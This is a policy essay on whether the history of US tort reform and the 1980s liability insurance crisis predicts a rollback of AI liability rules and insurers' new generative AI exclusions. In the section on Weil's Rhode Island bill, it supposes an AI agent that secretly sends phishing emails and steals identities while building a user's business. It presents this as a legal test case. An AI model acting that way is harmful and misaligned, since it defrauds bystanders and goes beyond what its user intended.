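The claim that nobody could match the reformers is the easiest to attack, because the victims' lawyers were organized even though the victims were scattered. The Association of Trial Lawyers of America moved its headquarters from Boston to Washington in 1977 and soon helped defeat a federal bill for no-fault car insurance. Congress did protect the makers of small planes in 1994 and restrict securities suits in 1995, so Herrington overstates the trial lawyers' record in calling the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 their first defeat there in 25 years. But Schwartz and Silverman, who wanted Congress to do more,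 concede that broad product liability reform failed there in the 1990s and that asbestos reform failed between 1998 and 2007.

Plaintiffs' lawyers fought tort reform because they earn a share of what their clients win. Lawyers for the families suing OpenAI have the same reason to fight a damages cap. But they earn no fee when a developer fails to publish a safety framework, so they have no similar reason to defend California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. If the campaign view is right, disclosure laws like these should be easier to roll back than tort liability.

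An ordinary cap on noneconomic damages, passed with doctors or trucking companies in mind, might protect AI companies from some lawsuits without any law about AI. According to work by the law professor Lucinda Finley, which Daniels and Martin cite, such caps most hurt women, children, the elderly and low-wage workers, because lost earnings make up little of their claims. A teenager who dies after months of talking to a chatbot usually had no salary, so a cap could make the case too small for a lawyer to take.

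### Priest's theory of enterprise liability

Many supporters of tort reform rely on a history of product liability that the Yale legal scholar George Priest set out in two articles, in 1985 and 1989. Pushaw (2025) summarizes and defends those articles in *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability*.

Enterprise liability is the theory that businesses should pay for the injuries their products cause, whether or not they were careless. Priest found that it rests on three assumptions. The first is that manufacturers have far more power than consumers over a product's safety and know far more about it. The second is that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost by charging every buyer slightly more. The third is that a company that has to pay for injuries will treat them as a cost of production and so have a reason to prevent them.

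Priest credits three scholars with turning these assumptions into law. From the 1930s, Fleming James argued that losses should move from injured people, who were usually poor, to companies that could spread them. Friedrich Kessler argued that buyers do not freely accept the terms in a standard contract when large firms offer them no others. William Prosser combined the two arguments and wrote them into section 402A of the Restatement.

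Prosser gave the Institute a list of 40 cases to show that courts were already moving towards strict liability. Priest read them two decades later and found that courts had clearly adopted strict product liability in only three, and possibly in five more. In the other 32, they had relaxed the old contract rules or relied on warranties or negligence. Priest concluded that Prosser had exaggerated the trend and that the Institute had approved the section without checking.

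In Priest's account, courts then took section 402A much further than its drafters intended. Of the 54 examples in its official comments, 51 concerned manufacturing defects, mostly in food and products for intimate use. Courts began applying strict liability to designs in the late 1960s and to warnings in the 1970s. Under one comment, a product was unreasonably dangerous only if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Priest thought the drafters meant this to protect sellers of products with familiar risks, but courts turned it into a test that plaintiffs could use against a design.

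Finally, Priest argued that if manufacturers always have more power, can always insure and should always bear the cost, the theory gives no reason to excuse them from liability in any case. Its "unavoidable implication", he wrote, is absolute liability, though he accepted that courts had never gone that far.

Other scholars dispute parts of this. Gary Schwartz (not the Schwartz of Schwartz and Silverman) thought strict liability grew out of decades of sympathy for consumers, from the New Deal to the 1960s. Paul Rubin and Martin Bailey attributed it more to trial lawyers, who stood to earn more from product cases. Pushaw replies that slow trends can't explain why so many states adopted section 402A within ten years. Michael Green argues that the drafters never meant to leave out designs and warnings, and Pushaw concedes that nobody can settle what they intended.

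Gregory Keating's objection matters most for AI. He denies that enterprise liability leads to absolute liability, because it covers only the characteristic risks of a business's activity. Under that approach, a court could hold a developer liable for harm typical of long conversations with a chatbot that flatters its users, and still reject a claim from someone who misread a recipe. But Keating admits that the line is hard to draw for design and warning defects, which are the kinds AI plaintiffs usually allege.

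### The correction view

On the correction view, tort reform was a justified response to judges who had overreached. The argument, again extended to AI, is:

1. Judges and scholars replaced contract and fault with open-ended liability, and no legislature or electorate voted for most of it.
2. The theory behind this liability had no natural limit, so courts kept extending it.
3. The expansion raised prices, drove useful products and services off the market, and hurt many of the people it aimed to help.
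4. Legislatures restored "balance" where courts "went too far", as Schwartz and Silverman put it.
5. People who want broad AI liability are making the same case for the same kind of rule, and it deserves the same answer.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, draws the comparison with AI most directly. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he says that Traynor, Prosser and their allies expected liability to start a "race to the top" in product safety. Supporters of AI liability now say that the market won't make AI safe enough and that regulators can't keep up, so liability should change the companies' incentives while insurers help with the cost. Ball thinks the earlier attempt was one of the worst policy failures in modern American history, and that such similar arguments should make people suspicious. (He sometimes calls Traynor's generation "tort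 reformers", in the phrase's original sense.)

A bad result last time would be a good reason for suspicion, but Ball admits that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved. His evidence is mostly about its downsides, such as vaccine makers leaving the market and towns removing diving boards. Priest's *The Modern Expansion of Tort Liability* (1991) reported that virtually all studies of specific modern rules found that they substantially disrupted markets, but called the evidence "thin." Rules that disrupt markets can still be worthwhile if they prevent enough injuries, so these downsides alone don't show that the policy failed.

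Ball's second essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* in Hyperdimensional, explains why defeating bills like SB 1047 would not protect AI companies. Tort law applies unless a statute overrides it, so judges could extend strict liability to AI without new legislation, and only a statute could then stop them. Ball doubts that AI can or should keep software's near-freedom from liability. He considers two compromises. A company could accept a central regulator in return for limits on its liability, or it could earn protection from lawsuits by following industry standards.

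Ball also sketches a more ambitious scheme in which AI systems would negotiate a contract for each commercial use, specifying who pays if something goes wrong. Participating companies would get a liability shield. He excludes catastrophes because he thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them. If a legislature adopted any of these ideas soon, the AI version of tort reform would come before most of the expansion in liability it was meant to correct.

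Others who share Ball's worries would keep more of the existing law. R Street's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* cites Priest and opposes the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would make developers liable for failing to meet broadly worded standards. It argues that when one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third deploys it, none of them can predict whom a court will blame, and that this uncertainty favours companies that can afford years of litigation. But R Street accepts that some liability is necessary, for instance when a defective system causes a tangible injury.

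Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, objects only to special rules for AI. He points out that a job candidate rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. Lyons would hold companies responsible for discrimination, fraud or negligence in each case. By that principle, courts should hear the cases of families suing over chatbots, and a liability shield for AI alone seems unfair.

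The weakest part of the correction view is its claim that legislatures restored the balance, and some of the best arguments against that claim come from people who blame the courts. Priest concluded in 1991 that the reforms had "only a slight relationship" to the sources of the problem. *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis* blames a risky legal climate but says that "quick-fix" reforms could not repair it. Ball says that the system built by Traynor's generation is still the law. If strict liability for designs and warnings caused the problem, capping damages for pain did not remove the cause.

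Schwartz and Silverman can point to some better-targeted statutes. Many states set a deadline for suits over old products, and many protected shops that had no part in designing what they sold. But the main correction to design-defect law came in 1998 from the American Law Institute, which had originally approved strict liability. In its new Restatement, the Institute told courts to weigh a design's risks against its benefits, which is close to a negligence test. Ball missed this at first and published a correction the following week. If courts overreach on AI, they might also correct themselves without legislation.

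### Weil's reply

Gabriel Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) argues for holding AI developers strictly liable. It responds to Kevin Frazier's AI Frontiers essay *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), which argued that judges and state officials lack the expertise to set rules for AI and that Congress should prevent a patchwork of state laws. Although Weil was not answering Priest or Ball, he addresses the correction view on several points.

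Weil points out that experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to settle on some estimate of the danger before it can write a sensible rule. Under strict liability, a company that thinks its system is safe can release it and pays only if it hurts someone.

Weil also thinks negligence is too narrow a test. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done less damage. He expects courts to ask, similarly, whether an AI developer used standard safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. A strictly liable company would have to consider both questions, because it would pay for the harm even if it had followed standard practices.

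The best argument for tort law over contracts is that tort law can protect bystanders. Unhappy customers can switch to another company, but a stranger whom an AI system defrauds doesn't have that option. Ball suggests that his contracts could provide compensation for third parties, but unless a law required it, the two sides negotiating a contract would have little reason to include it.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for such cases. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. The user was not careless, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, so under current law they may get nothing. Under the bill, the developer would pay if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that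 modified the system intended the conduct or could have foreseen it. For torts that require a state of mind, such as intent, the court would presume that the AI had it if the same behaviour would imply it in a person, and the developer could try to rebut this.

This is much narrower than the enterprise liability Priest described, since a developer would not pay for every injury its system causes. The dispute is about whether such a limit would last. Ball warns that definitions in liability law tend to erode, and section 402A is a good example if Priest's history is right. The Rhode Island limit would at least be in a statute rather than a drafter's comment, but judges would still have to decide what an AI system "intended."

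Weil answers worries about innovation by saying that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, companies will still invest heavily after paying for the harm they do. That is plausible for the largest developers. His essay doesn't address what would happen if insurers refused to cover smaller developers, and Ball says some towns could not buy insurance at all during the last liability crisis.

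### The weak-parallel view

No author has argued the weak-parallel view as a whole. It can draw on concessions by Priest, Ball and Schwartz and Silverman, and on the differences between tort law and the newer AI statutes. Its strongest form is probably this:

1. Tort reform was partial. It reduced what plaintiffs could collect, left most standards of liability alone and never produced a general federal law.
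2. Judges had made most of the liability that the reformers attacked. Legislators made the AI safety statutes and would have to reverse their own votes.
3. Injured people and their lawyers enforce tort law, and the lawyers made good villains. Officials enforce most of the AI statutes.
4. Voters in the 1980s could believe that they were paying for other people's lawsuits, but the public wants AI companies to answer for the harm they cause.
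5. The history of tort reform is therefore a poor guide to the future of AI rules.

How far tort reform succeeded depends on the measure. In *Dispatches from the Tort Wars*, Sebok finds it hard to avoid the conclusion that the movement was "very successful" politically. But a movement can win in most state legislatures and leave legal doctrine largely unchanged. Even then, the surviving doctrine makes little difference to an injured person whose case would no longer pay enough for a lawyer to take it.

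The failure of general reform in Congress is also weak evidence that a law for one industry would fail. Grey's *Removing Torts* describes how Congress protected airlines after the September 11 attacks, gun makers from suits over violent crime, and social media platforms from suits over what their users post. Lawmakers passed most of the liability shields she discusses in response to an event or a growing problem, but designed some to protect an industry in advance. Most of the shields offer victims no other compensation. AI companies could ask for a shield, as Ball suggests, without reviving the whole tort reform coalition.

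The differences in who made the rules and who enforces them apply mainly to statutes like SB 53, not to the chatbot lawsuits. Official enforcement isn't always safer either, because an attorney general can stop bringing cases.

The claim about public support is the easiest to challenge. People can tell a pollster that they favour strict rules and still vote the other way after a campaign about what the rules cost. In 2014 Californians voted on a measure that would have greatly raised the cap on malpractice damages their state had set in 1975. Although most voters were potential patients, two-thirds voted no, and the measure lost in every county, according to Schwartz and Silverman. It would also have required drug tests for doctors, so the vote wasn't a clean test of opinion on the cap. Public support would protect AI rules only if voters noticed a rollback and cared enough to punish the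 politicians responsible.

### Five questions that divide the views

The case for each view depends on what triggered the reversal. The correction view is stronger if court decisions were pushing up insurers' costs before premiums jumped, and if the states with the most expansive courts cut back liability the most. The campaign view is stronger if premiums jumped for other reasons and reformers used the jump to sell proposals they already had. The weak-parallel view is stronger if the trigger was an insurance shock that AI is unlikely to produce. Priest blamed the expansion of liability for the insurance crisis, but *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis* weighs four common explanations and finds none of them sufficient, so the reversal may have had more than one trigger.

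Critics of the American Tort Reform Association, including Joanne Doroshow, founder of the Center for Justice and Democracy, say it helped create and fund local groups that looked like grassroots campaigns. The campaign view is stronger if most of the tort reform coalition consisted of such groups, and the correction view is stronger if doctors, towns and charities joined because they had lost their own insurance. On the weak-parallel view, AI companies will struggle to find such allies, because SB 53's main duties fall on a few very large developers. That view would be weaker if hospitals, schools and small businesses started to face lawsuits over the AI systems they use.

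If the campaign view is right, public opinion should have moved after the advertising started, and legislators should have followed it. If opinion instead tracked real changes in lawsuits and prices, that would favour the correction view. It is also possible that lobbyists won over legislators while the public paid little attention. That would fit the idea that organised interests won, but not the idea that they won by shaping how everyone else saw the problem. It would undermine the weak-parallel view most, because public support can't protect AI rules if legislators ignore it.

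State legislatures passed most tort reform. If reformers chose the states because their opponents were weaker there, that supports the campaign view, and AI companies can be expected to seek rollbacks wherever resistance is lowest. If the correction view is right, each state should mainly have fixed the excesses of its own courts. The weak-parallel view is most plausible if rolling back AI rules would take a broad act of Congress, where general tort reform repeatedly failed. It is less plausible if states weaken their own AI laws, or if Congress is as willing to shield AI companies as it was to shield gun makers.

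One way to compare the three views is to look at how long tort reform's limits on lawsuits lasted. Many repeals and successful court challenges would favour the weak-parallel view, since the reversal would then have been less complete than it looked. Long survival is harder to interpret, because both of the other views predict it. It would favour the correction view if legislatures kept the limits after the original coalition had lost interest and there was no sign that injuries had increased. It would favour the campaign view if the limits survived only where business groups kept paying to defend them, or because the people they hurt never learned that the limits were the reason no lawyer would take their case.

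## What came before the reversal: insurance, litigation and the courts

Supporters of tort reform blamed lawsuits for the insurance crises of the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, and opponents blamed the insurers. The dispute matters for AI because, since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use a ready-made form to exclude generative AI from their standard liability policies.

### The order of events

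The malpractice insurance crisis of the mid-1970s came first. Some insurers stopped selling malpractice coverage, and legislatures reacted within about two years. In Campbell and colleagues' record of tort laws in every state from 1969 to 1990, the share of states with a cap on malpractice damages rose from 1 percent in 1973-74 to 26 percent by 1977-78.

Meanwhile, the number of product liability suits filed in federal courts rose from 1,579 in 1974 to 13,554 in 1985. Insurers did not raise their prices to match at first, because high interest rates in the early 1980s let them make money by investing the premiums.

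The price of general liability insurance, which covers businesses and public bodies against most injury claims, rose sharply in 1984 and 1985. Total premiums went from about $6.5 billion in 1984 to about $19.5 billion in 1987. These totals understate the rise in price because insurers also reduced cover by raising deductibles, lowering policy limits and adding exclusions. Many also replaced "occurrence" policies, which cover injuries that happen during the policy year no matter when the victim sues, with "claims-made" policies, which cover only claims made during that year.

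Some buyers couldn't get a policy at any price. According to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, the news from 1984 to the summer of 1986 was full of cities, charities and businesses without liability insurance. Cities and school districts limited the use of parks and playgrounds, and manufacturers withdrew products including vaccines and a model of Jeep. A town that lost its insurance had a grievance even if nobody had ever sued it. The think tank was advocating a position, though, and its examples don't show how common these problems were.

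In February 1986 the Tort Policy Working Group, a committee of federal agencies led by the Justice Department, published a report that blamed the insurance crisis mainly on tort law. It recommended going back to fault as the basis of liability, ending joint and several liability in most cases, and capping noneconomic damages at $100,000. This gave the reform coalition federal backing for laws that many of its members already wanted.

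During the 1980s, judges also became more willing to rule for manufacturers on questions that courts had been deciding in favour of injured people. James Henderson and Theodore Eisenberg found this in *The Quiet Revolution in Products Liability* (1990), which examined published opinions and the outcomes of federal cases. New statutes explained little of the shift. *What's Happening in Federal Court?* (Siegelman, 2019) reports a similar change across federal civil cases, with plaintiffs winning 70 percent of those decided in 1985 and 30 percent of those decided ten years later.

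Win rates are hard to interpret, though, because most cases settle. If defendants start settling the strong claims, the weak ones are left for the courts and plaintiffs lose more often, even if judges' views haven't changed. *A Statistical Profile of Pharmaceutical Industry Liability, 1976-1989* (Viscusi, Moore and Albright, 1994) provides some evidence of this. Drug companies lost more than 30 percent of their federal product liability cases in 1986 and fewer than 10 percent in 1989, while other manufacturers lost a growing share. A general shift among judges should have helped both groups. Viscusi and colleagues suggest that drug companies had become readier to settle after a run of huge verdicts. Henderson and Eisenberg's reading of the opinions is better evidence than the win rates, because an opinion shows what rule the judge applied.

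### How much litigation had grown

A few products accounted for much of the more than eightfold rise in federal product suits. Asbestos made up most federal product liability cases from 1987. Viscusi and colleagues excluded asbestos makers and tracked federal suits against 18 drug companies and 438 other manufacturers from 1976 to 1989. Even without asbestos, the surge was concentrated. In 1985 plaintiffs filed 1,319 suits against Merrell Dow, which made the morning sickness drug Bendectin, and 1,185 against A.H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield contraceptive. In 1986 the numbers fell to 140 and 302.

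The awards were also concentrated among a few companies. Merrell Dow lost 11 cases in 1986, with verdicts averaging $7.1 million. In 1984 Ford, General Motors and Chrysler lost 21 cases, with awards averaging more than $10 million. Those cases made up most of the roughly $300 million that federal courts awarded against manufacturers outside the drug industry that year. Even at their peak in 1986, federal awards against drug companies were only 0.05 percent of the companies' sales. That figure excludes state courts, settlements and legal fees, so the true cost was much higher. Merrell Dow had taken Bendectin off the market before it lost a single case, because its legal expenses almost equalled the drug's annual sales.

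These numbers don't describe the tort system as a whole. Ordinary accident suits, high-stakes suits over products and malpractice, and mass claims over diseases that take years to develop grew at different rates. A town worried about being sued over its playground had little in common with Merrell Dow, but an insurer might still have raised the town's premium. It had just seen how quickly one product could produce a thousand claims, and it couldn't be sure what courts would do next.

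Many state legislators voted for tort reform after the worst of the litigation was over, which makes it harder to argue that their laws ended the surge in lawsuits. Federal filings against drug companies peaked in 1985, and total awards against drug companies and other manufacturers had fallen sharply by 1987. Viscusi and colleagues count three states that passed general reforms with damages caps in 1985, nine in 1986 and sixteen in 1987. Laws take time to pass, so this timing doesn't show that legislators were insincere.

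### Why premiums tripled

Four explanations for the rise in premiums remain: growing liability, falling interest rates, the insurers' own pricing cycle, and collusion. Campbell and colleagues note that the Justice Department and the American Bar Association argued in reports that liability had pushed up premiums, while Kenneth Abraham, in a 1988 study, and other researchers attributed the rise to interest rates.

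Falling interest rates explain only part of the rise in premiums. An insurer invests the premium it collects now and pays the claim years later. To pay a claim of C dollars in t years at an interest rate of r, it needs C / (1 + r)^t today. For a $100 claim due in five years, that is $56.74 at 12 percent interest and $71.30 at 7 percent. Yields on five-year Treasury bonds fell by about this much between 1984 and 1986. A fall of that size requires the insurer to raise its premium by 26 percent, but premiums rose by 200 percent.

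Premiums are more sensitive to interest rates when claims take longer to pay. If the $100 is due in 15 years, the same fall in rates nearly doubles the premium, from $18.27 to $36.24. This helps explain why liability insurance suffered more than fire insurance, where insurers pay most claims quickly. Still, the fall in rates alone could triple the premium only if the average claim took about 24 years to pay.

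The pricing cycle accounts for part of the gap. In good years insurers compete by cutting prices, sometimes below the expected cost of claims. Losses then reduce their capital, so they can't safely sell as many policies. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, offer less cover at the same time. Suppose competition had pushed the price of the five-year policy down to $40 when the insurer needed $56.74. Raising it to the new sound price of $71.30 would be a 78 percent increase, and an insurer that also had to rebuild its capital would charge more. The cycle explains why the jump was so sudden and why the market eased towards the end of the decade. But few of the many earlier cycles had left towns without any cover.

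In *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987), Priest attributed the lack of cover to expanding liability. Insurance pools risks, and members stay in a pool only if the premium isn't too far above their own expected losses. Priest argued that expanding liability widened the differences in risk between members, so the safer ones left and the pool collapsed.

For example, suppose an insurer covers three day-care centres with expected claims of $80, $100 and $120 but can't tell which is which, so it charges each $100. Each centre will pay up to 50 percent more than its own expected claims, so all three stay. Then a court ruling raises the riskiest centre's expected claims to $420, and the average rises to $200. The two safer centres would pay at most $120 and $150, so they drop out, and the insurer has to charge the remaining one $420. Total expected claims have doubled, but the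 price has more than quadrupled and two of the three centres have no insurance.

This account cleverly explains how a moderate change in the law could cause a large change in the market. It depends on insurers being unable to separate good risks from bad ones, which is more plausible for new kinds of liability than for familiar ones. The timing also fits poorly. Courts had been expanding liability since 1963, but premiums tripled in three years, and availability then improved without an equally quick reversal in the law. If court doctrine had unravelled the insurance pool, the pool should have stayed unravelled for longer.

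The collusion theory reached the Supreme Court in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs alleged that four large insurers had conspired with reinsurers in London and the United States to change the standard general liability policy. The insurers allegedly wanted claims-made cover, a pollution exclusion and a limit on legal defence costs. The plaintiffs said the insurers had asked the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the industry's standard forms, to make the changes. When ISO didn't go far enough, the insurers allegedly got reinsurers to threaten to stop backing policies written on its forms.

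The federal McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust law, but not boycotts. The Court held that some of the alleged conduct could count as a boycott and that American antitrust law could apply to the London reinsurers. The defendants later settled, so no trial tested the facts. Even if every allegation was true, the plot mainly concerned policy terms. It could explain why a town's new policy no longer covered pollution, but it explains less well why premiums tripled across a market with many competing sellers.

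The most plausible explanation combines the first three. Growing and unpredictable liability raised the claims that insurers expected to pay, but high interest rates and competition kept premiums from rising to match for several years, so premiums jumped suddenly when rates fell. If this is right, supporters of the correction view can't use the size of that jump to measure how far courts had gone. Towns did lose their insurance, though, so the crisis was not an invention, as supporters of the campaign view might claim.

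Some responses to the insurance shortage changed insurance rather than tort law. In 1986 Congress made it easier for businesses and public bodies with similar risks to insure themselves together or buy insurance as a group. States such as Vermont encouraged companies to set up their own insurers. Damages caps were therefore not the only possible response to the shortage, though it led most states to limit liability in some way.

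### Which states cut liability back

All states went through the same national insurance crisis, but some passed many tort reforms and others passed none. To find out why, Deng and Zanjani (2018), in *What Drives Tort Reform Legislation?*, studied when each state first adopted each of the four main tort reforms between 1971 and 2005. Florida adopted nearly every reform, while nearby South Carolina adopted none of the four.

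Deng and Zanjani used a discrete-time hazard model, a method that medical researchers also use to study survival. For each year, it takes the states that haven't yet adopted a reform and estimates how each state's characteristics affect its chance of adopting that year. The characteristics included the size of interest groups, the amount and cost of litigation, party control, the state of the economy and what neighbouring states had done.

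The level of litigation was the strongest and most consistent predictor. Deng and Zanjani measured it by liability insurers' losses, the number of lawyers and the number of tort cases filed. States also acted sooner if Republicans controlled the government, if one party held both the legislature and the governorship, or if the state's Democrats were relatively conservative.

The states with the most litigation acted first, as both the correction view and the campaign view predict. The campaign view predicts this because companies that face more suits have more reason to lobby, whether or not the suits have merit. The measures are also imperfect. Insurers' losses include their own estimates of claims they haven't yet paid, and critics accused insurers of inflating those estimates during the crisis. The number of lawyers measures the strength of an interest group as well as the amount of litigation.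 Deng and Zanjani say that lobbying, ideology and concern for the public can all push a legislature in the same direction.

Campbell and colleagues put more weight on politics. They used 22 years of data on all 50 states to estimate how a change in a state's politics, or in its number of doctors or lawyers, affected the chance that a given reform was in force. They included a separate baseline for each state and each year, which removed any national trend, such as the insurance crisis, and fixed differences between states.

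A state with a Democratic legislature was 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a general damages cap than one where Republicans held both the legislature and the governorship. That is a large difference, since only about a fifth of states had such a cap by 1990. The voting records of a state's US senators mattered much less. If their score on a liberal group's 100-point scale rose by 10 points, the chance of a cap fell by less than one percentage point. But states with a divided legislature and a Democratic governor were more likely than Republican-controlled states to change the collateral source rule, perhaps as a compromise that avoided a cap. Most of the party effects on the total number of reforms were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

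States with more doctors per person were less likely to pass reforms that cut liability, while states with more lawyers were more likely to pass them. If lobbying alone explained the reforms, we would expect the opposite. Campbell and colleagues suggest that lawyers gain work from any change in the law. Deng and Zanjani's results point to a simpler explanation, which is that more lawyers means more lawsuits, and these increase demand for reform.

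Campbell and colleagues also found that each additional reform that cut liability was associated with output per worker 3.1 percent higher in retail and 8.9 percent higher in amusement and recreation, with no clear difference in manufacturing or health care. They caution that states that cut liability may also have passed other laws that helped business, that firms may have moved in from other states, or that companies may have looked more productive because injured people were now bearing some of their costs. When they tested reforms one at a time, most results were inconclusive.

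Studies of particular reforms also find that both litigation and politics played a role. *The Determinants of State-Level Caps on Punitive Damages* (Miceli and Stone, 2010) applied hazard models to data from 1981 to 2007 and found that legal costs and ideology both mattered to the adoption of caps. *Politico-Economic Determinants of Tort Reforms in Medical Malpractice* (Matter and Stutzer, 2015) identifies Republican legislators and governors as the main drivers of malpractice reforms. An insurance crisis wasn't always necessary. In the states that held out longest before capping noneconomic damages in malpractice cases, insurers' losses were not rising rapidly in the years just before the cap.

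Legislatures were most likely to act when there was a lot of litigation and the party in power was willing. Some states may already have a party in power that is willing to act on AI, but litigation over AI is only starting to appear.

### The same signs for AI in December 2026

| Sign before tort reform | AI in December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers write exclusions into standard policies | Three standard forms exclude generative AI, and large insurers have filed to use them or their own versions | Present |
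| Cover becomes expensive or unavailable | Replacement cover is scarce, but there is no known jump in premiums | Partial |
| Ordinary organisations lose cover | The exclusions can apply to any business that uses AI, but nobody knows how many policies contain them | Partial |
| Injury suits surge | Dozens of suits at most in the best-known groups, compared with thousands in the 1980s | Partial |
| Juries return very large verdicts | One over a driver-assistance system, none over a chatbot | Partial |
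| Judges narrow liability | No clear trend | Absent |

The insurance exclusions are the closest match. Until recently, a company's ordinary liability policy covered most AI-related losses because nothing in it excluded them, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI." Alan Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, reports that insurers are ending this coverage because a single AI error can repeat thousands of times before anyone notices. An insurer can cover one defective product but not an entire defective production run, especially when it has few past losses to base a price on. Insurers had much the same worry about Bendectin and asbestos.

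In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, the same body whose forms were at issue in *Hartford Fire*, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
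- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

The broadest form excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. This definition leaves room for disputes. Lyons's example of a dangerous AI error is a vision system that fails to spot defects on a production line. To apply the exclusion, an insurer would have to argue that a system that passes or rejects parts is creating "responses."

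Large insurers including W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had already filed by April to use these forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. A review of state filings found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year.

That number counts records in regulatory filings, not customers. An insurer typically files a form in each state before using it, so one exclusion can generate dozens of records, and each record might apply to no policies or to thousands. An insurance lawyer told Jergler in July that the filings probably meant insurers would soon adopt the exclusions, but that nobody would know how widely until policies came up for renewal. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that in September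 most insurers still had no AI wording in their policies.

A business that loses its AI cover may struggle to replace it. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that there is no "admitted" replacement, meaning one from an insurer that the state has licensed and whose terms it regulates. Buyers would have to use specialist insurers, which have fewer restrictions on what they charge. This is still much less severe than in the 1980s, when some towns could not buy a general liability policy at all. A contractor with an AI exclusion loses cover only for harm connected with AI, and would still be covered for an accident such as a falling ladder.

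The loss of cover could still surprise ordinary deployers. Rosanes gives the example of an employer that uses AI to investigate workplace accidents. If the AI's analysis contributed to a later injury, the insurer could refuse to pay under CG 40 47, even though the employer had never thought of itself as an AI company. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, quotes the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally as saying that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies, and reports that many have lost their AI cover without knowing it. Kenneally's company sells evidence that helps insurers price AI risk, so she has a reason to stress the gap. But if she is right, companies' lack of awareness also explains why there has been little protest. Unlike a cancelled policy, which companies notice at once, an exclusion may go unnoticed until an insurer refuses a claim.

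Cyber insurance is a more recent precedent with a different outcome. About twenty years ago insurers found that their ordinary policies covered hacking and data breaches, risks they had never priced. They added exclusions and, as Lyons recounts, a market in separate cyber policies then boomed. AI cover could develop in the same way, and the exclusions would then be inconvenient for a few years but would not start a political movement. The developers of the most advanced models would probably be harder to insure. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks involved and that the market is unlikely to fix this by itself. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a carefully designed legal requirement to carry insurance, which would encourage the major developers to form a specialised insurer,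 ideally one they owned together. Like the 1986 law on group insurance, this would address a shortage of insurance by changing how companies insure themselves.

The number of lawsuits is harder to judge because court statistics sort cases by type of claim rather than by the technology involved. The San Francisco group of chatbot injury cases, the largest so far, began with a dozen suits, while Merrell Dow alone faced more than 1,300 new federal suits in 1985. As in the early mass torts, many plaintiffs in the AI suits blame the same few products for similar injuries, so the number of suits could grow quickly if one plaintiff won at trial.

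State legislatures may allow more suits over AI. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (January 2026) described bills that would let people sue over AI companions, deepfakes, chatbots that don't disclose what they are, and prices set by algorithm. A Florida bill would have let minors and their guardians sue companion chatbot companies for up to $10,000 per violation. The article advised insurers to consider adding AI-specific terms to their policies. Insurers may therefore exclude AI from coverage because of suits that nobody can bring yet, and the insurance problem would then come before the litigation instead of after it.

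No jury has yet found a chatbot developer liable for injuring someone. The $6 million verdict against Meta and Google in March 2026 concerned social media, and it was small by the standards of the 1980s. The clearest warning to insurers came in August 2025, when a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving a driver who was using its Autopilot system. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict shows that jurors will punish a company for an automated system even when a human driver was also at fault. But a car crash is a familiar kind of case, and the plaintiffs didn't have to establish that a car is a product.

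Judges have so far shown little sign of turning against plaintiffs in AI cases. Most of the early rulings, including *Garcia*, let the plaintiffs continue, and the closest to a retreat is a state court's decision that social media platforms are not products. Judges in the 1980s had twenty years of pro-plaintiff rulings to reconsider, whereas most AI cases haven't got past the first round of motions.

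## Who joined the tort reform coalition, and who opposes AI rules

By 1986 the insurance shortage had given doctors, towns and small firms a reason to want less liability, which many large companies had wanted for years. The American Tort Reform Association (ATRA) brought them into one lobby. The American Council of Engineering Companies founded ATRA that year, and the American Medical Association joined soon afterwards, according to the association's *ATRA at a Glance*. ATRA now has affiliated coalitions in more than 40 states.

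### Engineers, doctors and towns

Consulting engineers, who started the tort reform movement, were particularly exposed to joint and several liability. If a building collapsed and the contractor was bankrupt, an insured engineering firm could be left paying the whole award. A town could face the same problem when an uninsured drunk driver crashed on a badly maintained road.

These members made the coalition look sympathetic. Every legislator has doctors, small businesses and local officials in the district, and they were complaining about premiums they paid themselves. An insurer or a drug company asking for the same law would have looked self-interested. Opponents also found it harder to argue that tort reform helped only big business, because limits on joint and several liability helped engineers and towns too.

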